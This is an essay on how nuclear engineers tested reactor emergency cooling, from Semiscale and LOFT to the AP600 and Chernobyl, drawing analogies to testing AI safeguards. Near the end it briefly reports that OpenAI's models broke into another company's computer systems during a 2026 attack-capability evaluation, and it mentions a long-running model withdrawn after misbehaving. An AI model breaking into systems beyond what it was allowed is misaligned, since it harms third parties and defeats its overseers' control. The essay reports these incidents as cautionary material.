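OpenAI could withdraw its long-running model after it misbehaved and replay the failures to check the repair. Nuclear engineers couldn't test a reactor's emergency cooling this way, because a realistic trial would have meant breaking a main pipe in a working power station. In the early 1970s they had computer models, a small test rig that had given alarming results, and a larger test reactor that was years behind schedule.

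### The accident and the safeguard

In a pressurized-water reactor, pumps drive water through the core at about 300°C, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. The uranium fuel sits in long metal tubes, called cladding, that hold in the radioactive material. If a main pipe breaks, the pressure collapses and most of the water escapes as a mix of liquid and steam within about half a minute, a phase engineers call the blowdown.

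The chain reaction then stops, because it needs water to slow the neutrons. But the fuel keeps giving off heat from radioactive decay, at first about 5% of full power (Leeper, 1973, *How safe are reactor emergency cooling systems?*). In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 150 megawatts, with very little water left to carry it away. The cladding can balloon and burst, or turn brittle and shatter, and eventually the core can melt.

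Emergency core cooling guards against this. Tanks of water under gas pressure empty into the reactor automatically once the reactor's pressure has fallen far enough, and pumps then keep up the supply. The water has to enter the vessel while steam is still rushing out, and reach the fuel before the heat deforms the rods so badly that water can't flow between them.

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had long treated the containment building around the reactor as the last line of defence. *ECCS Integrity Questioned*, a short history of the dispute, reports that a task force concluded in 1967 that a melting core could breach the containment in some severe accidents. From then on, the public's protection depended heavily on emergency cooling. But engineers had very little experimental evidence about how well it worked, Walker (2004) writes in *Three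 Mile Island*.

### Licences based on calculations

The Commission had been planning a test reactor in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), since the early 1960s. According to the OECD LOFT Project (1990), the original plan was a single experiment in which a small reactor would lose all its cooling and engineers would see whether the containment kept the radioactive material in. As commercial reactors grew and manufacturers fitted them with emergency cooling, the Commission changed LOFT's purpose to testing that cooling and checking the computer models used in licensing.

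The change required more elaborate piping and instruments. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* recounts that construction stopped from May 1968 to October 1970, and that the quality standards were so strict that manufacturers refused to bid for one of the pumps. The completion date slipped repeatedly, first to 1971 and eventually past 1973. Walker also blames weak management and reduced funding. Despite objections from its own regulatory staff, the Commission had moved money from safety research to the fast breeder, a new type of reactor that it hoped would secure the country's energy supply.

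Utilities built plants without waiting for LOFT, and eleven were operating by 1971. The Commission soon had more than fifty applications under review. It judged the plants' emergency cooling with computer programs that calculated how pressure, flow and temperature would change during the accident.

### The Semiscale tests

Between November 1970 and March 1971, engineers in Idaho ran tests on a much smaller rig called Semiscale. A bundle of 120 electrically heated rods replaced the core. The heated part was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. The engineers brought the water up to pressure, burst a metal disc to imitate a broken pipe, and let the emergency water flow in. According to Walker, about 90% of it left through the break without reaching the core.

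The engineers altered the rig from test to test, partly to find out why. Olson (1972), in *Semiscale Blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) Project Test Report*, describes the sequence:

| Test | What the engineers changed | What happened to the emergency water |
|---|---|---|
| 845 | First test with emergency water, fed into the gap beside the core | Steam swept it straight out |
| 846 | Fed the water into the chamber below the core, more slowly, and made the break smaller | Some collected, then left the vessel |
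| 847 | Adjusted the resistance to flow in the pipes | The same |
| 848 | Shut off the gas that drives the water in, once the tank was empty | The same |
| 849 | Opened a bypass around a low point where trapped water might build up pressure | The same |

In test 848 the tank supplied about 159 pounds of water, enough to cover the core, but the vessel never held more than about 75 pounds during the injection, too little to reach even the bottom of the core. For the first eight to ten seconds, steam flowing backwards through the core carried most of the emergency water out. As the steam slowed, water collected until it blocked the steam's way out. Pressure then built up behind the water and pushed it back and forth about twice a second. After the injection ended, nearly all the water left the vessel. Tests 848 and 849 ruled out two suspected causes, the driving gas and the low point in the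 pipes, but Olson concedes that the instruments weren't accurate enough to identify the mechanism for certain.

### What the small test could establish

The Commission and the industry replied, with good reason, that Semiscale was not a model of a power reactor. Olson warns that the differences make any direct extrapolation to a reactor invalid. The rig had only one cooling loop, and the break was in it. Large reactors have several, so emergency water can still enter through the unbroken ones. A smaller vessel also has more hot wall for each litre of water, and hot walls make steam. With a tenth of the height and width, it has ten times as much. In the tests Olson describes, the engineers had also switched the heaters off a second or more before the emergency water began to flow, but real fuel would have kept producing heat.

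Critics pointed to the failure of the computer models. Nobody had expected the water to leave, although Semiscale was meant to check the methods engineers used to predict such events. The Union of Concerned Scientists, then new and little known, called the computer programs "highly inadequate".

Both arguments are sound, because they concern different questions. If a model predicts that water will reach the core and the water doesn't, the model is wrong about that rig, however odd the rig is. The model might still be right about a power reactor, but engineers need some other reason to believe so. The result doesn't show that the cooling would fail in a full-size plant, so the Union went well beyond the evidence when it said that emergency cooling systems were "likely to fail".

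Walker notes that other Semiscale tests had turned out as predicted, and the Commission took some comfort from this. But if the rig was too different from a reactor for its failures to count against the design, these results couldn't be strong evidence for the design either.

### Rules before the evidence

The Commission set up a task force and tried to keep the results from the public while the task force worked. In June 1971, before the task force had finished, the Commission published interim criteria that took effect immediately, without the usual comment period. A company had to show by calculation that the cladding would stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C) after a main pipe broke. Some plants had to run at lower power to meet this limit.

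The criteria also required designers to assume that all the emergency water entering during the blowdown, a quarter to a third of the total supply, would be lost. This was a sensible use of the Semiscale result, because the Commission didn't need to know whether steam would carry the water out of a real reactor, provided the remaining water could cool the core. But the Commission still depended on calculations to show that the remaining water could do so.

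The Commission's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, accepted the criteria as "an interim solution only" and asked for more experiments. Their *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972) found some provisions clearly cautious and others possibly not cautious enough, but the overall balance adequate.

News of the tests leaked anyway, and critics demanded that the Commission stop issuing licences and shut down the operating plants. Public hearings opened on 27 January 1972. Ford and Kendall (1974), both active in the Union, list the participants as the Commission's regulatory staff, the four US reactor manufacturers, a group of eighteen utilities, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups.

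The hearings took up 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The most damaging revelation was that many of the Commission's own experts shared the critics' doubts. Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggested that cladding might swell enough to block the flow of water. Researchers also disagreed about the temperature at which the cladding would become brittle, which the industry put at 2,700°F or higher. Weinberg, the laboratory's director, wrote to the Commission's chairman, "I have a basic distrust of very elaborate calculations of complex situations". He distrusted them most when nobody had checked them with full-scale experiments. He wanted proof that the programs gave cautious answers wherever failure would be serious.

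Some of the doubters admitted errors in their own calculations when industry lawyers questioned them, and the interim criteria looked better as a result. Most of the doubters didn't accept the critics' claim that the criteria were indefensible. They thought the calculations were too uncertain for anyone to say how cautious the criteria were.

In August 1973 Leeper, the president of Aerojet Nuclear, argued for relying on models. His company ran the Idaho tests, so he had a stake in the programme. He proposed checking the models against many experiments of different sizes, each of which reproduced part of the accident well. One blew air up through a plexiglass vessel while water ran down, to show how much water the flow would carry away. Another used steam in a steel vessel, and comparing the two would show the effect of condensation. Other tests used full-length heated rods, and Leeper hoped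 to add measurements of routine fluctuations at working power stations. A model that predicted all of these results would have been much more trustworthy than one fitted to a single rig. However, scaling analysis was still needed to work out which results applied at full size, and LOFT was the only planned test of the whole accident with nuclear fuel.

### Pessimistic assumptions in place of tests

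The Commission issued its final rule on 28 December 1973, nearly five years before LOFT first ran such a test. The rule followed the staff's recommendations almost exactly. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) gives their reasoning. The staff agreed that nobody could predict the accident accurately, but argued that the calculation only had to come out worse than the real accident would. They defined a conservatism as "an item less favorable than reality", and wanted enough of these to make it acceptably unlikely that a real accident would be worse than the calculated one.

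Where evidence was missing, the staff required companies to make an unfavourable assumption. For example, there was no acceptable test of what the main pumps would do during the blowdown, so companies had to assume that the pumps had seized by the time emergency water refilled the core. Seized pumps obstruct the escaping steam and slow the refilling. The staff also lowered the limit on cladding temperature to 2,200°F (1,204°C) and added a limit on how much of the metal could oxidise, based on experiments with brittle cladding. The temperature limit applied to the hottest rod, so about 80% of the rods would stay below 1,900°F.

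It can be hard to tell which assumption is the pessimistic one. High pressure in the containment building is the worst case for whether the building will burst, but low pressure is worse for the core, because the water then returns more slowly and carries away less heat. Swollen cladding is even harder to judge, because early swelling traps heat in the fuel and raises the peak temperature, but late swelling can lower it. The staff concluded that companies had to calculate when swelling would happen instead of choosing one "safe" value.

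One manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had calculated that swelling would raise the peak temperature by only 51°F and argued that everyone could ignore it. The staff refused, partly because a single calculation for one reactor and one break size couldn't show that all the others were safe, and partly because they thought 51°F could matter.

The critics' best question was how anyone could know that the assumptions were pessimistic enough. They asked the staff whether changes within the known range of uncertainty could turn a calculated success into a failure. The staff replied that the question made no sense in that form, because measuring the total uncertainty requires a realistic estimate, and the licensing calculations were deliberately unrealistic. They were technically correct, but they were also conceding that nobody could say how large the safety margin was. The staff could cite more realistic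 calculations by several participants, which all gave much lower temperatures, but those came from the same kind of computer model that was in dispute.

Margins also cost money, and the staff expected that some plants would have to cut their output by as much as 20%. Industry officials said the rule could be prohibitively expensive and would add little safety. Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the changes "merely cosmetic" and wanted cuts of 50% or more. The rule settled what companies had to do in the meantime, but the two sides disagreed so much about the same calculations that it clearly hadn't settled how the cooling would perform.

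The dispute led to improvements. Westinghouse, another manufacturer, redesigned its fuel to lower the peak temperature after an accident, and the industry began new experiments. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted more changes of this kind. Its *Report on Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1973) recommended cooling systems with so much spare flow that engineers could judge them without elaborate calculations. Weinberg had made a similar point about radiation limits.

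The committee also thought that limiting the power of new, larger reactors at first was a prudent way to gain operating experience. This resembles the early steps of a staged pilot, and it reduces the heat that emergency cooling would have to remove. But it provides little evidence about the emergency cooling itself, because a reactor can run for years at any power without a main pipe breaking. Its operators will learn how the fuel behaves in normal use, but not whether emergency water would reach it.

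### LOFT's results

LOFT ran its first experiment with nuclear heat on 9 December 1978, at about half power, according to Reeder and Berta's *The Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) Facility*. It was much closer to a commercial plant than Semiscale had been, with a nuclear core of up to 50 megawatts, one working loop to represent three unbroken ones, and a separate broken loop. It had about a fiftieth of the power and volume of a full-size plant, and its core was 1.7 metres long, a little under half the normal length.

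Engineers ran three tests of large breaks with nuclear heat between 1978 and 1981. The emergency cooling controlled the temperature in all of them, and the cladding stayed much cooler than the licensing calculations had predicted. This is good evidence that the rule was cautious, as the Commission intended.

Some of that difference probably came from LOFT's size. Early in the accident, before the emergency supply took effect, water briefly rewetted the fuel and considerably lowered its peak temperature. According to the OECD LOFT Project's account, this effect seemed likely to be much less important in a full-size core. When other countries joined the programme in the 1980s, British experts proposed another test under conditions chosen to minimise the rewetting, and the team ran it in February 1984. LOFT had therefore made the accident look milder than it might be in a power station, whereas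 Semiscale may have made it look worse.

LOFT's results were also useful for checking the computer models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over reactor regulation in 1975, had two versions of its programs. Bennett, Tong and Murley explain in *Light Water Reactor Safety Research in the United States* that one version contained the pessimistic assumptions required for licensing, while the other gave a "best estimate" of what would happen. Engineers could test the best estimates against LOFT's measurements and see how much margin the pessimistic version added.

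In 1988, after about fifteen years of requiring pessimistic calculations, the regulator changed the rule to allow realistic ones. A company could use a best estimate if it also calculated the uncertainty and showed a high probability that the reactor would stay within the limits. The staff had said they would need essentially this analysis before they could answer the critics' question. Companies could also keep using the pessimistic method.

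Dozens of commercial reactors were running by December 1978, so any bad results from LOFT would have come very late. The courts had already declined to make regulators wait for better evidence. Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1974) summarises a ruling that upheld the licence of the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. The judges thought it too speculative to weigh the costs and benefits of running the plant at reduced power under criteria that didn't exist yet. A year later, the same court upheld a refusal to shut down 20 plants or reduce their power, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. NRC* (1975) reports. Missile planners called this kind of overlap between testing and use concurrency. It turned out well for large breaks, but regulators didn't know it would when they issued the licences.

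### The small leak at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, less than four months after LOFT's first nuclear test, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water through a much smaller opening, a relief valve that had stuck open. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the system had too much water and turned the pumps down. Much of the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped.

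The large-break tests had hardly any relevance to this accident. The critical period after a large break lasts a minute or two and the equipment acts by itself, whereas a small leak can go on for hours, which gives people time to make things better or worse. The 1973 rule required companies to assume that pumps would seize and water would be lost, but even very pessimistic assumptions about one accident provide little protection against a different one.

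Engineers had known about small leaks. The regulator's safety reports covered some 47 kinds of event that could start an accident, according to Bennett and colleagues, but the large loss of coolant received most of the research attention because of its severity and the hearings. LOFT's programme did include smaller breaks, which Reeder and Berta list as a later series, but the team's main aim was to test the largest break at full power as soon as possible. Starting with the worst case seemed reasonable, since a system that can replace water escaping from a severed main pipe should also keep up with a leaking valve, provided nobody turns the system down.

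After the accident, the LOFT team changed its plans and ran 25 more tests, covering small breaks, equipment failures and combinations of the two. EG&G Idaho (1985) describes many small-break experiments in later versions of Semiscale, including some on how operators should run the main pumps during a leak. Semiscale had been too unlike a reactor to settle the argument of 1971, but it was still useful for comparing one response with another.

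*ECCS Integrity Questioned* reports that a very similar accident happened 18 months before the one at Three Mile Island, at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, which was running at very low power and escaped serious damage. Bert Dunn, a safety manager at the company, realised that the wrong response by operators could cause a serious accident. He drafted instructions that would probably have saved the core at Three Mile Island, but they never reached the plants' operators.

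## The AP600 reactor: how scaled tests replaced a prototype

During the Three Mile Island accident, the emergency pumps started correctly, but the operators turned them down. From 1985 Westinghouse developed the AP600, a 600-megawatt reactor whose emergency cooling would need neither pumps nor operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) certified the design in December 1999 without requiring a prototype, a full-scale first unit that shows a design works before anyone builds others. The NRC relied instead on computer programs that Westinghouse had checked against tests of single components and scale models. In 1992 Westinghouse and the NRC had disagreed about how realistic the scale models had to be.

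### Cooling a reactor by gravity

Passive safety systems work by gravity, by natural circulation (hot water rises and cold water sinks) or by stored energy such as compressed gas. A few valves have to open, but no pump or diesel generator has to run. Gangloff, in *Westinghouse AP600 Advanced Nuclear Plant Design*, describes the equipment. In a small leak it would act in this order:

1. Valves open below two "core makeup tanks", which stand above the reactor's pipes and hold cold water at the reactor's own pressure. The cold water sinks into the reactor, and hot water or steam takes its place.
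2. When the level in the tanks falls to 75%, the first of four stages of relief valves opens and lets steam out, which lowers the pressure.
3. Below 700 pounds per square inch (psi), compressed gas pushes in water from two more tanks.
4. As the makeup tanks empty further, the other relief valves open. With the pressure almost gone, water drains in from a large storage tank.
5. Over the following days the water boils, and the steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment and runs back. Air and water cool the steel from outside.

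Ten metres of water exert only about 1 bar of pressure, while the reactor runs at about 155 bar (2,250 psi), so gravity cannot push water from the storage tank into the reactor until the relief valves have lowered the reactor's pressure. The makeup tanks can work at full pressure only because pipes connect their tops to the reactor, which equalizes the pressure. The flow then depends on how much heavier cold water is than hot.

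James Taylor, the head of the NRC's staff, told the commissioners in January 1992 that such systems had no proven performance history. In *Integral System Testing Requirements for Westinghouse's AP600 Plant* (1992), Taylor explained that many of them relied on small differences in temperature, pressure or height, and that nothing could force water past an obstruction such as a sticking valve.

### The rule on prototypes

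US rules gave Westinghouse a choice. The current version, section 50.43(e) of Title 10 of the federal regulations, covers reactors that differ significantly from older water-cooled designs or that use passive or other innovative means of safety. eCFR's *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications* gives the text as it stood in June 2026, with two ways to comply:

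- The company shows by analysis, tests, experience or a combination that each safety feature works and that the features don't interfere with one another unacceptably. It also needs enough data to check its computer programs over normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents.
- The company tests a prototype plant over the same range of conditions. The NRC may set extra requirements for the site, the safety features and the way the plant runs, to protect people during the tests.

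The prototype option is difficult because the range includes accidents. A company would have to deliberately put a full-size reactor through them, and engineers had built the much smaller LOFT reactor to avoid doing that.

An earlier version of the rule applied in 1992. The NRC's staff never asked Westinghouse for a prototype, and the dispute was over which smaller tests could replace one.

### The dispute of 1992

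Westinghouse planned to test the main components separately and then the whole system in a quarter-height model at Oregon State University, at up to about 300 psi. *Need for NRC-Sponsored Confirmatory Integral System Testing of the Westinghouse AP600 Design* (Taylor, 1992) reports that the company thought the greatest uncertainties arose at low pressure. For the earlier part of an accident, it would rely on computer programs checked against the component tests.

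The staff identified at least four kinds of accident that could set off the passive systems while the pressure was still fairly high, and worried about three of them: a small leak, a ruptured steam generator tube and a broken steam line. The level in the makeup tanks controls the relief valves, so anything that stopped the tanks from draining would delay the valves, and the storage tank can't deliver its water until they open. Early calculations had shown several such failures. In one, water circulated between a makeup tank and the reactor's pipes, injection stopped, and the core could have ended up uncovered.

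Taylor warned that these calculations should be treated with extreme caution, since nobody had fully checked the programs against test data. But he also thought component tests couldn't settle the question. In a component test, engineers choose the pressure and flow at each end of the component, whereas in an accident these keep changing and depend on the rest of the plant. The AP600 also had ordinary pumps as its first line of defence, and operators might switch them on in the middle of an accident and disturb the passive systems.

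The staff therefore wanted a test of the whole system at full height and full pressure. Alternatively, Westinghouse could change the design, for example by adding a reliable way to inject water at high pressure. Taylor pointed to the Babcock & Wilcox reactors, the type at Three Mile Island. Engineers did not fully understand how those plants behaved as a whole until tests in a full-height, full-pressure facility after the accident.

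Westinghouse's *AP600 Response to NRC Staff Concerns Related to High Pressure, Full Height* (1992) argued that the existing test plan was sufficient. The makeup tank test would run from 20 to 2,250 psi, and the tests would use full-size relief valves. Gravity already drove the cooling during small leaks in existing plants. Although the Oregon model ran at much lower pressure than a real reactor, it could start full of circulating water, as a reactor would be early in a leak. The response was good on how each component would behave but weaker on how components would interact at high pressure, because it relied on a low-pressure model and the same computer programs that the tests were supposed to check.

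The commissioners heard both sides on 11 March. The memo that followed, *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1992), contains no ruling on the full-height test, only a request that the staff tell the public promptly if the NRC no longer needed its own low-pressure facility. Ward, who chaired the NRC's independent advisory committee, suggested that several organisations could share the cost of a full-height test, and had doubts about the foreign facilities under consideration. By July both Westinghouse and the NRC were planning tests of the whole system, according to the committee's letter *Integral System and Separate Effects Testing in Support of the Westinghouse AP600* (1992).

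Westinghouse did in the end run the kind of test the staff had asked for, at a facility called SPES-2 in Piacenza, Italy. Gangloff and the *AP1000 Design Control Document* describe the main parts of the programme:

| Test | Size | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Core makeup tank | One-eighth diameter, half height | Draining at all working pressures |
| Relief valves (Casaccia, Italy) | Full size | 21 releases of steam, 24 of steam and water |
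| Emergency heat exchanger | Three full-length tubes | Heat passing into the storage tank |
| Containment | One-eighth scale | Cooling by air and water |
| Whole system, Oregon State | Quarter height, low pressure | Small leaks and long-term cooling |
| Whole system, SPES-2 | Full height, full pressure | 13 small leaks, ruptured steam generator tubes, a broken steam line |

The NRC also ran its own tests, at Oregon State and at the ROSA facility in Japan. Gangloff, who worked for Westinghouse, reports that the results confirmed the computer programs, though in some cases the engineers used the data to refine them. The NRC approved the design in September 1998. It then invited comments on certification, and *Final Rule* (Travers, 1999) notes that the only one it received didn't address the design.

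### Scaling analysis: a worked example

Engineers use scaling analysis to calculate which results from a smaller test facility also apply to the full-size system. The ROSA test facility, for example, has about the same heights and working pressure as the AP600 but only about a thirtieth of the volume.

The pressure that drives water out of a makeup tank depends on the densities of cold and hot water, on gravity and on height. Taking round figures and a height of 10 metres:

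driving pressure = (1,000 − 750) kg/m³ × 9.8 m/s² × 10 m ≈ 24,500 pascals, or about 0.25 bar

This is roughly a six-hundredth of the reactor's pressure, which explains the staff's concern about small disturbances. Every term is the same in the model and the plant, so the driving pressure is also the same. If the engineers also match the pipes' resistance, the water moves at the same speed over the same height, and each stage of the accident takes as long as it would in the plant. Electric heaters replace the fuel and provide a thirtieth of the plant's power, so each litre of water receives the same heat as in the plant.

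A quarter-height model has a quarter of the driving pressure. Speed varies with the square root of pressure, so the water moves half as fast. But it travels only a quarter of the distance, so the accident runs about twice as fast. Engineers can allow for this, but Taylor noted that reducing the height adds distortion, particularly in systems that depend on natural circulation.

Full height also has a disadvantage, which is heat loss through the walls. A model with the plant's height but 1/30 of its volume has to be √30, or about 5.5, times narrower. Its wall area is also smaller by a factor of 5.5, while its heat supply is smaller by a factor of 30. If each square metre of wall loses heat at the same rate as in the plant, the share of the heat that escapes through the walls is 5.5 times as large.

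The next table applies this to three full-height facilities that the NRC considered. It assumes that the plant loses 1% of its heat through the walls and has a 30-inch-wide pipe, and that everything shrinks in proportion.

| Facility | Volume scale | Heat lost through walls | Width of the 30-inch pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSA-IV, Japan | 1:30 | 5.5% | 5.5 inches |
| Bethsy, France | 1:70 | 8.4% | 3.6 inches |
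| Semiscale, later version | 1:1,700 | 41% | 0.7 inches |

Water can run along the bottom of a wide pipe while steam passes above it, but in a very narrow pipe, surface tension can hold the water together in plugs that block the steam. A tall, thin model also has little room to imitate the flow in a wide vessel, where steam can rise on one side while water falls on the other. An NRC study estimated that a pipe must be at least two to three inches wide to limit the effects of surface tension, and Semiscale was far too narrow by that standard. Taylor gives similar reasons for rejecting Semiscale. In slow accidents, heat lost through the walls and stored in the metal had made it behave unlike a large reactor, and its narrow pipes sometimes prevented realistic flow.

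Although ROSA was a larger model, it had one cold pipe in each cooling loop where the AP600 has two, so it couldn't represent the connections to both makeup tanks without modification. The NRC staff preferred to build a new facility in the United States, at an extra cost of $18–20 million, but modifying a foreign one would cost perhaps $5 million and take less time. They also asked the commissioners whether the NRC's own tests could finish after certification, and argued that this was acceptable because the tests would only confirm a safety margin.

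### Deciding what a test must reproduce

No model can reproduce every physical process in an accident, so engineers first have to decide which ones matter. Experts divide the accident into phases, list the processes in each phase and rate how strongly each one affects safety. The result is called a phenomena identification and ranking table. A test facility then has to reproduce the highly rated processes well, but can distort the others. For a small leak in the AP600, the draining of the makeup tanks matters throughout the early phases, and the flow from the storage tank matters only later.

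Westinghouse's *Conclusions and Application of Scaling Studies* (2001) compares the two main test facilities, SPES-2 and one at Oregon State. SPES-2 represented a small leak well until the fourth stage of relief valves opened, but its own fourth-stage valves were too large, which distorted what followed. The Oregon State facility represented the later, low-pressure phases well. At least one facility was adequate for each important phase, and the two overlapped during the changeover to the storage tank, so the engineers could compare results at different scales. Westinghouse concluded that distortions are inevitable in any facility and that having several facilities is valuable.

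By 2001 the company was relying on the kind of test it had called unnecessary in 1992 for the high-pressure phases. But the same report supports part of the company's earlier argument, since the initial fall in pressure is much the same as in older reactors and doesn't threaten the cooling of the core. The staff's demand was still reasonable, because in 1992 the only evidence that the systems wouldn't interfere with one another at high pressure came from programs that nobody had checked for that purpose.

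For AI safeguards, the forecasts of rare failures by Jones and colleagues serve part of the same purpose as the reactor calculation. However, they rely on a trend fitted to data, while the reactor calculation relies on physical laws that hold at both sizes. A tester would also need a ranked list of what the test has to reproduce. Google DeepMind's experience with its probes shows that this list should include prompt length.

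### From the AP600 to the AP1000

Westinghouse then designed a larger version, the AP1000, and argued that the AP600 tests were sufficient for it too. The company's *AP1000 PIRT and Scaling Assessment* (2001) repeats the ranking for the new design and checks each old test against it. The main change in the ranking concerned the period after the last relief valves open, when escaping steam can carry water out of the reactor. This might matter more in the AP1000, which produces more heat for each litre of coolant.

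The NRC certified the AP1000 in 2006. Some had objected that the design relied too much on passive systems and was an unsafe variation on the AP600. In *AP1000 Design Certification* (2006), the NRC replied that it had required tests of the passive systems, and that it had also required some ordinary backup systems to be available more of the time to compensate for any remaining uncertainty.

Another objection was that the NRC had not made Westinghouse build and test a prototype of the large fourth-stage relief valve. The NRC answered that the valves would have to pass tests under an engineering code. It had also calculated that if they failed ten times as often as assumed, the estimated frequency of core damage would triple, to 6 in 10 million per year. That is still very low, but the calculation implies that these valves accounted for about a fifth of the original estimate. Weinberg also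 distrusted figures like this as too small to check.

### Tests for the first plants only

Some questions could be answered only at a finished plant. The AP600 rule requires certain special tests before operation, but only at the first plant or the first three plants. Travers explains that later plants must either repeat the tests or justify applying the earlier results. This amounts to a full-size pilot stage, with results that apply only to later plants shown to be similar enough. Such tests can't reproduce a real accident with hot fuel. Nobody has built an AP600, so nobody has run these tests on one.

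### The reactor pilot programme of 2025 and 2026

Westinghouse could cite 40 years of experience with water-cooled reactors. Companies with less familiar designs have less experience to cite, and the US government has made it easier for them to build test reactors. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pilot programme that aimed to bring at least three reactors to criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The Department of Energy chose 11 projects that August and authorises the tests itself, so they don't need an NRC licence.

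Rigzone's *4 US Advanced Nuclear Reactors Successfully Demonstrated, DOE Says* reports that four reactors met the deadline. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) reports that the year's total was seven new designs by 22 November, including two at a federal research centre in Nevada.

The first, Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, was tested at "zero power", with a chain reaction but hardly any heat. The test could check the physics of the core and the controls, which Antares emphasised, but not whether the reactor stays cool after an accident. The department therefore went too far in saying that the test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely", as Rigzone's *Antares Successfully Tests Nuclear Microreactor* quotes it.

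Tests at power come next. Antares plans to run a successor at full electrical power for six months in 2027. Another company, Radiant, plans five phases of testing, from first criticality to the equivalent of 60 days at full power. In November it was going through the last safety review before loading fuel. Aalo Atomics expects its first electricity-producing reactor in 2027 but is already expanding into a factory for mass production, so any fault that appears only at power could be expensive.

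Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*, which supports the programme, argues that nuclear projects have often run into trouble because the first commercial plant was also the first real test. On that view, even a small test reactor is useful because it exposes problems while they are cheaper to fix.

In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies use data from these and military demonstrations in applications for commercial licences. Defense Daily's *NRC Finalizes DoE, Pentagon-Authorized Reactor Regulatory Path* describes the rule as a third pathway. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that applicants must identify differences in design, site or hazards between the demonstration and the commercial plant. A company with only zero-power results would therefore still need other evidence about cooling.

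Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, fear that the rule could weaken independent oversight, partly because some of the data may be classified. The NRC says it will still review every application independently and that safety standards haven't changed, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Its capacity to carry out those reviews is less certain because it has been losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who had left were the most senior and experienced.

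## Two tests that caused the harm: Chernobyl in 1986 and an AI evaluation in 2026

A realistic test can itself do harm, so the NRC can impose extra requirements to protect people when a company tests a prototype reactor. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a trial of a safety measure. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's computer systems while OpenAI was measuring how well they could carry out such attacks.

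### The turbine test at Chernobyl

A reactor's cooling pumps need electricity. If the plant loses its supply, diesel generators take over, but they need time to start. The designers of the RBMK, the Soviet reactor type at Chernobyl, proposed to run the pumps in the meantime from the plant's turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam stops and can still generate some power.

The main source on the test is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group revised its first account and reprinted the findings of a later Soviet commission. The design relied on the turbine idea, but Unit 4 went into service in December 1983 without a test of it. Engineers had tried it at Unit 3 in 1982, but the turbine couldn't supply suitable current for long enough. They modified the equipment and tested it again in 1984 and 1985. In 1985 the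 voltage still fell too quickly, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so the 1986 test was to try two new voltage regulators.

None of these trials had damaged a reactor, which probably made the next one look routine. But three trials without an accident are very weak evidence of safety, because by the exact formula for small trials they are compatible with an accident rate of up to 63%.

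The plan called for running the reactor at 700 megawatts of thermal power, about 22% of its maximum. At 14:00 on 25 April the staff disconnected the emergency cooling, as planned, so that it wouldn't come on by mistake. The controller of the Kiev power grid then asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor ran at about half power for another nine hours with its emergency cooling off.

Shortly after midnight, the power fell to about 30 megawatts while an engineer was switching between automatic control systems. It is still unclear whether the engineer made a mistake or the equipment failed. At low power, xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel and slows the chain reaction. To raise the power again, the staff pulled out almost all the control rods, but they reached only 200 megawatts. The IAEA's group writes that the staff "did not stop and think" but changed the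 test conditions on the spot.

Losing water stops the chain reaction in the American reactors from the cooling dispute. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons and the water mostly absorbs them, so when more water turns to steam, the power can rise, which produces more steam. At 200 megawatts this effect was strong, and the water was entering the core only about 3°C below boiling.

The control rods also had a fault. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing part, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, there was water beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite first pushed this water out of the bottom of the core, which raised the power there. Full insertion took 18 seconds.

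The test began at 01:23:04, and 36 seconds later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the Soviet commission could not establish. Three seconds later the power had passed 530 megawatts, and within ten seconds fuel channels were bursting. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Temperature Runaway*, gives 31 deaths, not counting later cancers, and about 7,000 injuries.

The commission found no rise in power while the turbine was slowing down and concluded that pressing the shutdown button set off the accident. The IAEA's group thinks the control rods were probably decisive, but that slower pumps and extra steam may have contributed.

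### Which of the mistakes mattered

The first Soviet account blamed the operators, partly for disabling protections. Besides disconnecting the emergency cooling, they had blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when both turbines stopped, and they had left one low-water alarm at a less sensitive setting. The IAEA's group now thinks none of this caused the accident. Normal procedures required the operators to block the turbine signal at such low power. If they had left it on, the signal would have dropped the same faulty rods and might have destroyed the reactor half a minute earlier.

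The emergency shutdown failed even though nobody had switched it off. It could work only if enough control rods were already partly inserted. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods, but a calculation after the accident gave eight. The operators probably didn't know this figure, because the instrument that calculated it was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to do so. They also thought the limit existed to keep the power even across the core, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

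Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the rod fault in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but never made them.

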